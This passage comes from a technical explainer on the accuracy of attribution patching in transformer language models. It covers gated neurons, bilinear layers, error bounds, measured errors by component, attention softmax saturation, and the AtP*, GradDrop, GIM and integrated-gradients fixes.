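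| Orthogonal output | Perpendicular | Perpendicular | Not determined |

("Aligned" includes pointing in exactly opposite directions.)

In enrichment and depletion neurons, the gate and up inputs depend on nearly the same direction in the stream, so almost any patch that changes one also changes the other. If the weights point the same way, both inputs rise or fall together, and the product term is positive while the gate is open. If they point in opposite directions, one input rises as the other falls and the term is negative, as in the example where the estimate predicted a rise of 4 that didn't happen. Gerstner and Schütze describe a depletion neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose gate and up weights have a cosine of −0.72.

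In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons write to a direction that they also read, and more than 80% of those belong to the conditional enrichment class. Depletion neurons are mostly in the last few layers. Across all 12 models, the cosine similarity between gate and up weights is usually close to zero.

Perpendicular gate and up weights do not imply that the product term is usually small. Prompt pairs are designed to change something specific, and both sets of weights can respond to that change. For example, with gate weights (1, 0) and up weights (0, 1), a change in the direction (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 with each. By contrast, for a patch in a random direction, perpendicular weights make δg and δu unrelated, and positive and negative product terms tend to cancel over many patches.

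More generally, if two weight vectors of length 1 have cosine c, and the patch changes the stream by a vector of length L, then

largest possible δg · δu = L² · (1 + c) / 2

Perpendicular weights can therefore produce half as large a product as identical ones.

Gerstner and Schütze call this pattern, in which a neuron uses two quite different weight vectors to detect one concept, "double checking". It makes the neuron more precise. With identical weights, the neuron activates on half of all directions. With perpendicular weights, it activates strongly and positively only when both inputs are positive, which is true for a quarter of directions. One neuron in OLMo-7B promotes "well" when both its inputs indicate that "well" is already a likely next word, for example after "Oh,". A patch that removed this information would lower both factors.

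They found double checking in several hand-picked neurons from the last layers and suspect that it is common, but they did not count how often it occurs. A researcher can't determine how common it is from the weights alone, but can measure δg and δu directly because both runs already contain the necessary activations.

### Layers without a gate function

Some researchers have studied bilinear layers, which keep the multiplication but drop the gate function. The whole error inside such a layer then comes from the product, and they can calculate it from the weights. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that for any chosen output direction, the layer's output is

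output = xᵀQx

where x is the layer's normalised input and Q is a symmetric matrix computed from the gate, up and output weights. Each entry of Q says how strongly a pair of input coordinates interact. If a patch changes x by d, then

change in output = 2xᵀQd + dᵀQd

The first term is the gradient estimate and the second is its exact error. There are no higher-order terms, so a second-order correction is exact at this layer for a patch of any size. A SwiGLU layer has no such formula, because the product also depends on where each gate lies on its activation curve.

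The matrix can also be split into independent parts:

xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

Each eigenvector vᵢ is a direction in the input, and the eigenvalue λᵢ measures how strongly the square of the input's component along vᵢ affects the output. The directions do not interact, so the effect of a patch is the sum of its effects along each direction.

Pearce and colleagues used this method to find a circuit that reverses sentiment in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. One output feature activates on negation words such as "not" and promotes positive words such as "good" as the next token. Its main inputs are features for negation and features that promote negative words such as "bad". The two kinds interact strongly with each other but hardly at all with themselves, so the output feature depends on both being present. If neither were present in the base run, the gradient for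 each would be close to zero, and almost all of the effect of adding both would come from a product term.

The eigenvalues show the same structure. Two stand out, 0.62 and −0.66, and a pair of nearly equal size and opposite sign is what a product of two perpendicular directions produces:

ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)²

An approximation using only these two directions had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation. The paper describes this circuit as cherry-picked, but it also reports tests of many features in three language models. When a feature was active, two eigenvectors were usually enough for a correlation above 0.75.

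In one set of language-model experiments, bilinear layers reached the same loss as SwiGLU for equal training time and a slightly higher loss for equal data. However, the exact formula covers only one layer. Two bilinear layers in a row produce fourth powers of the input, and attention and normalisation add further nonlinear steps.

Some neurons in existing SwiGLU models are nearly bilinear. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) studies the extreme activations of a few tokens in a few coordinates of the residual stream. In Llama 2 7B, an early MLP layer creates these values and a late one cancels them. For the affected tokens, the SiLU in these layers leaves its input almost unchanged, and the gate and up weights of the neurons responsible point in nearly the same direction. The output in each affected coordinate is then roughly λ(s · x)², where s is the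 single dominant direction.

Gradient estimates are inaccurate for such a square even though the gate is in its linear range. If a patch raises s · x from 0.1 to 1, the square rises by 0.99, but the estimate from the starting gradient is 0.18.

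## How large are the errors, and where in the network do they arise?

The size of the error depends mainly on where the researcher patches. In measurements by Zhang and Wang, the typical estimate is off by 4–7% of the true effect for an attention head or a post-activation, by about a third for a pre-activation, and by almost half for a whole MLP output or residual-stream vector. They attribute most of the error to the layers after the patch. This is correct for most sites, but at a pre-activation, the neuron's own activation function appears to cause most of the error.

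### The quadratic term and the remainder

The approximation error is the quadratic term ½ δᵀHδ plus a remainder R, which contains all the higher-order terms. The second derivative H covers every step between the patched activation and the output, including the neuron's own function if the patch is at a pre-activation. The remainder depends on how much H changes as the activation moves from its base-run value to its source-run value:

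R = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) · δᵀ[H(a + tδ) − H(a)]δ dt

To limit the size of R, Zhang and Wang assume that H changes at a bounded rate. After a fraction t of the patch, it may differ from its starting value by at most L · t · ‖δ‖, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the patch difference and L is some finite constant. The integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1 is 1/6, so

|R| ≤ L‖δ‖³ / 6

GELU, SiLU and softmax (which turns attention scores into weights) meet this condition, and so does normalisation unless the vector it rescales has zero variance. ReLU doesn't, because its slope jumps at zero.

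L can be as large as necessary, so the assumption is mild but doesn't guarantee that R is small. For the SiLU neuron that goes from −4 to 2, the quadratic term is −0.59 and the remainder is +2.74, although Zhang and Wang call the quadratic term dominant.

They checked the bound on attention heads, estimating L from the curvature at the start, middle and end of each patch. In GPT-2 small, the bound held for 82.4% of 2,877 head-prompt pairs and was typically 3.4 times as large as the actual remainder. In Gemma-2-2B, it held for 95.0% of 4,152 pairs and was typically 7.6 times as large. The bound would always hold with the true L, so a failure means the estimate of L was too low or rounding affected the result.

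The GPT-2 failures were concentrated in the first layer, where the median estimate of L was 0.065. The median fell steadily with depth, to 0.0001 in the last layer, as expected if the curvature comes from the layers after the patch. Gemma-2-2B showed no such trend.

Adding the quadratic term to the estimate reduced the median error by 72–90% for attention heads and by 56–67% for pre-activations, so this term accounts for most of the error at those sites. For post-activations, the reduction was only 2–7%. The small error that remains must come from higher-order terms or from something other than curvature. Rounding is one possibility, because a single neuron's effect can be tiny and the experiments did some calculations in reduced precision.

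### Measured errors by component

For their general measurements, Zhang and Wang usually used 20 factual prompts per model, with more for some of the attention-head tests. They made the source prompts by random token replacement. In the GELU models, they sampled 256 neurons from each layer.

| Site | Model | MLP type | Median error | Component–prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | Pythia-410M | GELU | 4.1% | 20,993 |
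| Attention head | GPT-2 small | GELU | 5.1% | 5,760 |
| Attention head | Qwen2.5-1.5B | SwiGLU | 5.4% | 11,680 |
| Attention head | Gemma-2-2B | GeGLU | 7.4% | 19,749 |
| Post-activation | Pythia-410M | GELU | 4.3% | 2,943 |
| Post-activation | Pythia-2.8B | GELU | 6.2% | 27,393 |
| Pre-activation | GPT-2 small | GELU | 32.8% | 4,320 |
| Pre-activation | Pythia-410M | GELU | 35.2% | 5,871 |
| Pre-activation | Pythia-2.8B | GELU | 35.4% | 27,393 |
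| Residual stream | GPT-2 small | GELU | 42.1% | 240 |
| Residual stream | Pythia-410M | GELU | 45.4% | 480 |
| Whole MLP output | Qwen2.5-1.5B | SwiGLU | 45.6% | 980 |

The large errors for the residual stream and for whole MLP outputs fit Nanda's guess that the method would fail for large patches. The estimate grows in proportion to the patch difference, but the quadratic term grows with its square, so doubling that difference roughly doubles the relative error. A residual-stream vector contains the outputs of all earlier layers, so replacing it is a much larger change than replacing one head's output. Kramár and colleagues cite this guess but didn't test it, because they studied only finer components.

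However, the length of the patch difference doesn't predict the error across models. In the tests of the bound, the median head patch was 4.81 units long in Gemma-2-2B and 0.73 in GPT-2 small, but Gemma's median error is less than 1.5 times GPT-2's. The two models' activations may have different scales, in which case a long patch in one can be equivalent to a short patch in the other.

The error also depends on where the replacement activations come from. In Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and Wang found that the median error for heads rose from 7.4% to 16.1% when the replacement activations came from a different prompt, and to 18.3% when they were set to zero. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the medians were 4.9% with activations from another prompt and 13.2% with zeros. The figures of 4–7% therefore apply to one fairly mild kind of patch.

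The median error of 35% for pre-activations also needs some care, because it counts a neuron with almost no effect as much as an important one. Suppose a GELU neuron goes from −1 to −0.8, near the lowest point of its curve. Its output changes by −0.011, while the gradient estimate is −0.017. The relative error is 54%, but the absolute error is 0.006, which would rarely matter. The measurements don't separate neurons like this one from neurons that switch on or off, where errors are more serious.

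### Errors on the most important components

The median understates the error on the attention heads that researchers care about most. Zhang and Wang also averaged the absolute errors on the five heads with the largest true effects and divided the average by the range of true effects. The result was at least 14.8% in 13 of 14 combinations of model and task. It was 68.7% for Pythia-410M on factual completion, although the median error over all heads on such prompts was 4.1%.

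Part of that 68.7% may not come from the linear approximation. Integrated gradients converges to the exact effect as the number of steps increases if it follows a single head's own path from the base-run value to the source-run value. With ten steps, its error was still 63.9% by the same measure. Either ten steps are far too few for these heads, or the measure includes some discrepancy not caused by curvature.

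A difference between typical and important components could also help explain why the medians are low when Syed and colleagues (2023) found an R² of only 0.27 for edges. The largest values influence R² the most, and the outlying edges in that study were ones where the tangent overshot, but such outliers barely affect a median. The two studies also differ in model, task and type of component, so their results don't contradict each other.

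In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in an example on GPT-2. They also measured attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two separate sets of prompts for each task. Among heads measured in both sets, the correlation between errors in the two sets ranged from 0.57 to 0.81.

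Averaging over more prompts makes a score less noisy, but it doesn't remove the bias from errors that recur in this way. After averaging, the errors of different heads also mostly had the same sign, and the absolute value of their mean was 81–96% of the mean of their absolute values.

### The neuron's own curve or the later layers?

Zhang and Wang conclude that the error comes mainly from the later network, not from local curvature. As their main evidence, they compare M″, the second derivative of the metric with respect to a component's activation, with the curvature of the component's own function, which is f″(z) for a pre-activation z. Across three model families, M″ was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and the correlation between them was only 0.04.

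If m(h) is again the metric as a function of the post-activation, M″ is the sum of two terms: m″(h) · f′(z)², which comes from the curvature of the later network, and m′(h) · f″(z), which comes from the neuron's own curvature. Finding out which source contributes more would require comparing these two terms. Zhang and Wang compare M″ with f″(z) alone, leaving out the factor m′(h), which is how much the metric changes per unit of the neuron's output.

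Without that factor, the comparison can give the reported pattern even if the later network is perfectly linear. Here are four invented neurons for which m″ is zero, so that all the curvature is their own:

| Neuron | Own curvature f″ | Metric change per unit of output m′ | Network curvature M″ | M″ ÷ f″ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
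| D | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The network curvature is 2 to 20 times the local curvature, and the correlation between the two is exactly zero. The ratio can also be high because the neuron's second derivative, f″, is tiny away from the bend. For a GELU neuron at −4, f″ is only −0.002, so even slight curvature downstream would be many times larger.

The comparison is therefore not a fair test of where the error comes from. It shows that a researcher can't predict the error from f″ alone. It doesn't prove that the later network is unimportant, because a ratio of 66 would require a very large m′ if everything downstream were linear, and Zhang and Wang don't report m′.

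A better test splits the error directly. Let Δf be the change in the neuron's output. Patching the pre-activation or the post-activation has the same true effect Δ, so

error at the pre-activation = [Δ − m′(h) · Δf] + m′(h) · [Δf − f′(z) · δ]

The first part is the error at the post-activation, which can come only from later steps. The second part is the error from the neuron's own curve, converted into units of the metric. The split is exact for a patch of any size. The second part equals the difference between the two gradient estimates, so a researcher can compute it for every neuron without activation patching.

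Zhang and Wang's medians allow a rough version of this calculation. In Pythia-410M, the median error is 35.2% at pre-activations and 4.3% at post-activations, and the gap in Pythia-2.8B is similar. Subtracting medians gives only an approximation, and the two Pythia-410M samples differ in size. Even so, the later network seems unlikely to be the main cause of a 35% error if its own contribution is typically around 4–6%.

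Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. To see how the choice of metric affects the error, they measured 128 pre-activations in layer 23 of Pythia-410M, which is the last of its 24 layers because numbering starts at 0.

| Metric | Error at pre-activations in the last layer |
|---|---|
| Logit of the correct token | 33.3% |
| Difference between two logits | 38.9% |
| Log-probability of the correct token | 40.9% |

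When the metric is a single logit, the only nonlinear step after the neuron is the final normalisation, and one neuron among thousands should have little effect on that. The error is still 33.3%, close to the 35.2% for neurons throughout the model, so almost all of it must come from the GELU. Using the log-probability adds another nonlinear step at the output, which may explain the somewhat higher error in the last row.

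Zhang and Wang also point out that earlier "local" repairs don't work well. Two of them lowered the pre-activation error in Pythia-410M from 35.2%, one to only 33.8% and the other to 31.4%. But these repairs mainly change how the gradient passes through attention, not through the neuron's activation function, so we can't infer from their small effect how much error the activation function causes.

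### Where the later layers do matter

The conclusion holds by construction for the other sites in the table of errors. In GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, an attention head's output, a post-activation or a whole MLP output reaches the residual stream through linear steps, so any curvature must come later. Much of it may still come from the activation functions of later neurons.

Normalisation could also cause errors, because it follows every write to the residual stream. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* tested this by comparing attribution patching with activation patching in GPT-2 small and in a version of the model without normalisation. On indirect-object prompts, removing normalisation did not improve the attribution estimates, though the researchers had expected it to. In this model and task, most of the error seems to come from attention and the MLPs.

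A small error in the later layers can also become a large relative error through cancellation. Part of a neuron's effect goes straight to the output through the residual stream, and part goes through later layers. Suppose the direct part is +1.00 and the indirect part is −0.95, for a true total of +0.05. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect part by 5%, it gives −0.9975, and the estimated total is +0.0025, which is 20 times too small.

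Kramár and colleagues found evidence of this cancellation in Pythia-12B. They examined three neurons that had large true effects but low estimates on a prompt pair that asks for a city's country. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the size of the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among nodes with any direct effect, so the indirect effect must have cancelled most of the direct one. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation behind its low estimate must have been between different indirect paths.

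These neurons were measured at their post-activations, which shows that a site with a low typical error can still have rare large errors, and that a large relative error isn't always a sign of strong curvature.

### Neurons in gated models

Zhang and Wang measured single neurons only in GELU models, so their results don't show how large the errors are at the gate input of a SwiGLU or GeGLU neuron.

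The measurements on attention heads give some indirect evidence about gating, because the error for a head includes any product terms that arise in later gated neurons. The median errors are 5.4% and 7.4% in the two gated models, compared with 4.1% and 5.1% in the two GELU models. This suggests that gating doesn't greatly increase the error for a typical head, although the models differ in many other ways.

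Zhang and colleagues later tested individual neurons in larger gated models. In Gemma-2-9B, they patched all 14,336 neurons in each of three layers, on 30 prompts for each of three tasks. The total absolute error was 1.5% of the total absolute true effect on the indirect-object task, 1.8% on factual completion and 1.4% on subject-verb agreement. In Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, which use SwiGLU, the error was at most 2% in four of six combinations of model and task. In the other two, exactly measuring the effects of the 16 neurons with the largest estimates brought it below 2%.

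These results aren't directly comparable with the much higher 35% for pre-activations, because a ratio of sums gives more weight to neurons with large effects, while a median weights every neuron equally. The paper doesn't specify whether the patches replace the gate input, the up input or their product. Errors this low suggest the product, since an estimate at that site avoids both errors that arise inside a gated neuron. If so, the result supports using the product to rank neurons, but the error at the gate input remains unmeasured.

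A smaller, exploratory study, *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, did patch the product, in Gemma-2-2B. The base prompt was "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the source prompt replaced Dallas with San Francisco. The metric was the logit of "Sacramento" minus the logit of "Austin", and it was −6.15 before patching. The study ranked neurons by the patch difference times the gradient, then patched the highest-ranked neurons together.

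The estimate was good at finding neurons that mattered. Patching the 100 highest-ranked neurons shifted the metric by 11.06, compared with 0.05 for randomly chosen neurons. With only the later layers (18 to 25) considered, patching five neurons was enough to change the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento.

The estimates were less accurate about the size of the change. For a set of neurons in layer 19, the summed estimates predicted a shift of 7.70, which was 35% more than the actual shift of 5.71. In the other runs, predictions were close for a few neurons and increasingly too high for larger sets. The study suggests that normalisation and later layers dampened the change. Gemma 2 normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, so even a patch to the product immediately passes through a nonlinear step.

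The excess could come from curvature along each neuron's own patch, but also from interactions between neurons. The measured shift is a joint effect that includes these interactions, while a sum of separate estimates omits them even when each estimate is exact. Selection adds a further bias, because the study chose the neurons with the largest positive estimates for the layer 19 test, which favours neurons whose estimates happen to be too high. Patching each selected neuron on its own would separate the approximation errors from the interactions, and comparing those results with a random sample of neurons would show how much the selection contributed.

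## What do attention and normalisation layers add to the error?

A neuron's effect reaches the output partly through later attention heads, and attribution patching can miss most of this part when an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, because the gradient through the softmax is then small. The gradient is also small when a head attends to several positions with similar content. Whether this small gradient is an error depends on whether the patch changes one attention score or several, which may explain why tests of the proposed repair disagree. Separately, when a neuron's effects along two paths nearly cancel, a small error on one path can be as large as the total effect. Normalisation layers seem to add less error for a single neuron.

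### Attention weights close to 0 or 1

An attention head compares a query vector at one position with a key vector at every position it can attend to. Each dot product of query and key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight at position j = exp(score at j) / sum of exp(score) over all positions

The head's output is the sum of the positions' value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. If a patch changes only one position's score, that position's weight w follows a sigmoid curve, as Kramár and colleagues point out. The slope is w(1 − w), which is 0.25 when w is 0.5 and almost zero when w is near 0 or 1.

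| Base-run weight → source-run weight | Change in score | True change in weight | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 → 0.88 | +8 | +0.88 | +0.02 |
| 0.9975 → 0.12 | −8 | −0.88 | −0.02 |
| 0.30 → 0.70 | +1.69 | +0.40 | +0.36 |
| 0.50 → 0.9997 | +8 | +0.50 | +2.00 |

In the first two rows, the estimate misses 98% of the change. In the last row, it is four times too large. The moderate change in the third row gives an error of only 11%, which fits Nanda's guess that the method would work for such changes. The gradient through an attention weight does vanish when the weight is "fully activated", unlike the gradient through a GELU or SiLU neuron.

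A single neuron among thousands is unlikely to change a score by 8. If it raises the score in the first row by 0.1, the estimate is only about 5% too low, even though the weight is deep in saturation. Saturation is therefore more likely to cause a large error when the patch replaces a whole query, key or residual-stream vector.

Attention contains products, as a gated neuron does, and the gradient omits the term that arises when a patch changes both factors. Changing both the query and the key adds such a term to the attention score, and changing both an attention weight and its value vector adds another to the head's output.

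A researcher can measure how much of an effect depends on attention weights by repeating the patch with every later attention pattern frozen at its base-run values. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, define the part of the effect that runs through attention weights as what this freezing removes. Relevance patching leaves this part out because it treats attention weights as constants.

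### Recomputing the softmax

Kramár and colleagues proposed two fixes in 2024 and named the combined method AtP*. One fix replaces the gradient of the softmax with an exact calculation. For a patch to a query, it works as follows:

1. Combine the query from the source run with the keys from the base run to get the patched scores.
2. Apply the softmax to get the patched weights.
3. Subtract the base-run weights.
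4. Multiply each difference by the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight, and add up the results.

Suppose the metric rises by 2 per unit of the weight in the first row of the table and doesn't depend on the other weights. The ordinary estimate is 0.04, while the fix gives 1.76, which is exact if everything after the softmax is linear.

Keys are harder to correct, because a key affects the scores of every later position's query. Doing the calculation separately for each key takes time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. But changing one score leaves the other weights in the same proportions to each other, so the new weight at one position determines all the rest. Using this reduces the time to the square of the length. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

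One of the two fixes in AtP* applies only to nodes that feed directly into the softmax, so it doesn't cover neurons. A neuron's estimate still relies on the gradient of every later softmax, and AtP* for neurons uses only the other fix.

When researchers score an edge from a neuron to a later query or key, they can estimate the change in that query or key and then recompute the softmax. On short prompts, this multiplies the compute needed to score the edge by about half the number of tokens.

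Kramár and colleagues describe a similar fix for edges into an MLP neuron. It estimates the change in the neuron's pre-activation and then applies the activation function exactly. For a SiLU neuron that goes from −4 to 2, this gives a change in output of +1.83, instead of the gradient estimate of −0.32. The fix adds no multiplications if every neuron is its own node. Kramár and colleagues calculated how much computation these edge methods need but did not test their accuracy.

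### Cancellation between paths

The other fix in AtP*, GradDrop, deals with cancellation. In the earlier example, a neuron's direct effect of +1.00 and indirect effect of −0.95 nearly cancelled. A 5% error in the indirect effect reduced the estimated total from +0.05 to +0.0025, which moves such a neuron far down the ranking.

GradDrop computes one estimate for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. It then sums the absolute values of these estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one, because a neuron's estimate is zero when the blocked layer is its own.

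Suppose the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect goes through layer 9. Blocking layer 9 leaves only the direct effect, so that estimate is 1.00. Blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten layers leaves the estimate at 0.0025. The score is

(1.00 + 0 + 10 × 0.0025) / 11 = 0.093

This is nearly twice the true effect but 37 times the original estimate, so the neuron is much harder to overlook. The benefit shrinks in deeper models if only one layer causes the cancellation. With 100 layers, the same neuron would score 0.013.

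GradDrop is therefore a way to rank candidates for activation patching, not a more accurate estimate of the effect, and it discards its sign. It needs one backward pass per layer, although reusing intermediate results cuts the computation by about half.

### What AtP* achieved for neurons and for attention

Kramár and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ran separate experiments on neurons and on attention nodes (queries, keys, values and head outputs). They measured the number of forward passes needed to find and confirm the nodes with the largest true effects.

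For attention nodes, most of the improvement came from computing the softmax exactly. On a pair of prompts about which country Barcelona or Beijing is in, plain attribution patching gave low ranks to many important queries and keys in Pythia-12B. Patching many of these nodes changed an attention weight considerably, as one would expect from saturation. Recomputing the softmax corrected most of the ranks, and GradDrop added a smaller improvement.

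Plain attribution patching already worked well for neurons, missing only a small minority of nodes. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three worst misses on the city prompt. But cancellation tends to depend on the prompt pair, so averaging over many pairs reduces GradDrop's benefit. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommended plain attribution patching for neurons on a set of prompts, and AtP* for a single pair. For attention nodes on a set of prompts, they recommended the exact softmax without GradDrop.

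These results concern ranks, so they don't show how much either fix reduces the approximation error. They also come only from GELU models. On the indirect-object task, AtP* did notably worse when the researchers reversed the patch, inserting clean activations into the corrupted run. They had no satisfactory explanation for this.

### Freezing the normalisation scale

A normalisation layer divides the residual-stream vector by a measure of its size. Nanda suggested treating this divisor as a constant in the backward pass when patching large components, because a patch often changes the vector's direction much more than its length.

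Kramár and colleagues analysed the simplest case, a model that only divides a vector by its length. Suppose the base-run vector is (1, 0) and the source-run vector is (0, 1). Normalisation leaves both unchanged, so the true result is (0, 1). The frozen version predicts this correctly, but the ordinary gradient predicts (1, 1). If the source-run vector is instead (1.2, 0), the true result is (1, 0). The ordinary gradient predicts this correctly, but the frozen version predicts (1.2, 0).

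In general, freezing helps when the two vectors have the same length, and nearly always when the angle between them is more than 60 degrees. It mostly does harm when they are close together. Patching one neuron barely changes the stream, so this analysis gives little reason to freeze the scale for neurons. Attribution patching is also no more accurate in a version of GPT-2 small without normalisation, which suggests that there is little error to remove.

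### When several positions carry the same information

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes another reason why gradients on attention scores can be small. If a head attends equally to two positions with the same value vector, lowering one score moves weight to the other position, so the output hardly changes. The paper calls this "attention self-repair".

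Write s for the attention weights and g for the gradient of the metric with respect to each weight. The gradient with respect to the score at position j is

gradient at score j = sⱼ · Σ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ), summed over all other positions k

Raising one score raises its own weight and lowers all the others, so only differences between the g values matter. To prove that the gradient shrinks, Edin and colleagues divide the positions into those with a weight above some small threshold ε and those below it. They assume that g is the same at all positions above the threshold, which is true if their value vectors are identical. For a position j above the threshold, the terms for other such positions are then zero. Each remaining term contains a weight of at most ε, so

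|gradient at score j| ≤ ε · sⱼ · Σ |gⱼ − gₖ|, summed over the positions k below the threshold

In real models the g values are similar rather than equal, so the gradient is small but not zero.

In this example, three positions have scores of 5, 5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, and the metric is the head's output. The attention weights are 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003. The last column of the table uses weights from a flatter softmax, the fix that Edin and colleagues propose.

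| Scores lowered by 10 | True change in output | Ordinary gradient | Gradient with flatter weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two high scores | −0.003 | −0.017 | −0.19 |
| Both high scores | −0.98 | −0.033 | −0.38 |

If a patch changes a single key, it lowers only one of the two scores. Its true effect is close to zero, so the small ordinary gradient is roughly correct. But a patch to the query can lower both scores at once. The true effect is then −0.98, and the ordinary gradient misses 97% of it.

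Edin and colleagues looked for this pattern among the most important attention weights in several models. They found it in every input, an average of 65 to 1,200 times depending on the model and dataset. The exact counts mean little because they depend on thresholds chosen only to give a manageable set of cases. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a greater effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

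### A backward pass aimed at joint effects

Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), leaves the forward pass alone and makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It recomputes the softmax after dividing all scores by 2, which makes the weights more even, and uses these weights in the gradient.
- It freezes the scale of every normalisation layer.
- It halves the gradient at three multiplications: query times key, attention weight times value, and gate times up input.

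The flatter weights give some influence to positions that the head almost ignores. These positions have different values from the attended ones, so the gradient no longer cancels. In the table, this moves the estimate closer to the true effect when both scores change and further from it when only one does. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the right choice depends on how many interacting scores a patch would change, and that they "naively assumed" it always changes all of them.

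Halving has a similar limitation. It is right when a patch removes both factors completely, but it makes the estimate worse when a patch changes them only a little. In their example, the query is 4X and the key is 5X, so the score is 20X². If X falls from 3 to 0, the score falls by 180. The gradient estimate is 360, and halving it gives the exact answer. If X falls only from 3 to 2, the score falls by 100. The gradient estimate is 120, and halving it gives 60. The same applies to gated neurons if we ignore the curve of the gate function.

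An ablation study suggests that the softmax change, the most original part of GIM, contributes least. Edin and colleagues used the method to score input tokens, then measured how far the model's output fell when they replaced the highest-scoring tokens. The average over the 30 combinations of model and dataset was 0.67 for the full method, 0.66 without the softmax change, 0.55 without frozen normalisation and 0.36 without halving.

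The benefit of freezing is consistent with the analysis by Kramár and colleagues, because replacing a token's embedding changes the whole residual-stream vector at that position. Freezing might not bring the same benefit when patching single neurons.

### Why tests of GIM disagree

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on a public benchmark for finding circuits, which ranks edges by their scores and measures the faithfulness of circuits of many sizes. Its performance ratio is the average faithfulness over all sizes. Its model distance is the average gap between faithfulness and 1, so a lower distance is better. Zhang and Wang instead compared GIM's scores for individual heads and neurons with those from activation patching.

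| Test | Attribution patching | GIM |
|---|---|---|
| Performance ratio, mean of 11 model–task pairs | 0.93 | 2.13 |
| Model distance, mean of 11 model–task pairs | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Error for heads, Pythia-410M, 20 prompts | 4.4% | 2.6% |
| Error for pre-activations, Pythia-410M, 20 prompts | 35.2% | 31.4% |
| Error for top five heads, GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 54.7% |
| Error for top five heads, Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7% | 75.1% |
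| Error for top five heads, GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.1% | 41.4% |

GIM reduced the error for heads by 41% in the 20-prompt comparison. But on the five heads with the largest true effects, it was significantly worse than attribution patching for 12 of 13 model–task pairs. The exception was the greater-than task in GPT-2 small.

GIM's advantage on the benchmark comes almost entirely from the performance ratio. A ratio above 1 means that the circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, because they leave out edges that work against that answer. GIM evidently separates helpful edges from harmful ones well. It is only slightly better than attribution patching on model distance, which measures how closely the circuits match the full model. Edin and colleagues consider that measure flawed because it penalises methods for finding edges with strong negative effects.

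Zhang and Wang explain the conflict by noting that their error measures the distance from a head's isolated effect, while a circuit's faithfulness depends on the joint effect of many edges. The benchmark contains good evidence for this explanation, because it includes results on three model–task pairs for activation patching of single edges, which measures isolated effects exactly. GIM's performance ratio was about the same as activation patching's on one pair (2.24 against 2.30) and far higher on the other two (2.02 against 1.21, and 2.47 against 0.85), where its model distance was also much lower. If benchmark scores depended mainly on accurate isolated effects, an approximation should not beat the exact method by so much.

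However, Zhang and Wang's own results conflict even though they all use isolated effects as the standard, so different targets can't explain the conflict. A more likely reason is that the 20-prompt comparison covers all heads, most of which have small effects, while the other covers only the top five. A change to the gradient can improve the typical estimate but distort the largest ones. GIM also identified fewer of the true top five heads on eight of nine model–task pairs, so the distortion affects ranking as well as scale. On this evidence, plain attribution patching is better for choosing which heads to patch individually.

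It is also unclear whether Zhang and Wang tested all of GIM. They say that they followed the public implementation, but they describe only the change to the softmax, not frozen normalisation or halving. They also wrote their own version of AtP*, which reduced the error for heads to 2.9% but hardly helped for pre-activations. However, they describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose "activation region changes", which is not what Kramár and colleagues proposed, so these results are weak evidence about the original AtP*.

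## Does averaging gradients along a path remove the error?

Averaging removes the error if only one activation moves along the path. The average gradient times the patch difference then converges to the activation-patching effect as the number of steps grows, however curved the response is. But this version takes more computation than activation patching. The versions that researchers apply to whole models move many activations at once, so their scores reflect a joint effect and can differ in size and even in sign from the effect of patching one activation alone.

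### Integrated gradients and completeness

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017 to explain a network's output in terms of its inputs. The method moves all inputs together in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x, and gives input i the score

score of input i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network's output. The integral is the average gradient along the line. The scores have a property called completeness: they add up to F(x) − F(x′), the whole change in the output. (The completeness of a circuit is a different property, despite the name.) As Arora and colleagues point out, completeness implies a second property, sensitivity. If only one input differs from the baseline and the output changes, that input's score can't be zero. Attribution patching lacks this property, because it gives a score of zero to an inactive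 ReLU neuron that the patch switches on.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. When the gated neuron's gate input goes from −4 to 2 while its up input goes from 0.1 to 3, its output rises by 5.29. Integrated gradients assigns 4.89 of this to the gate input and 0.40 to the up input, because the gate opens late on the path, when the up input is already large. The Shapley value also satisfies completeness, but it assigns 2.84 to the gate input and 2.45 to the up input.

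### Moving one activation alone

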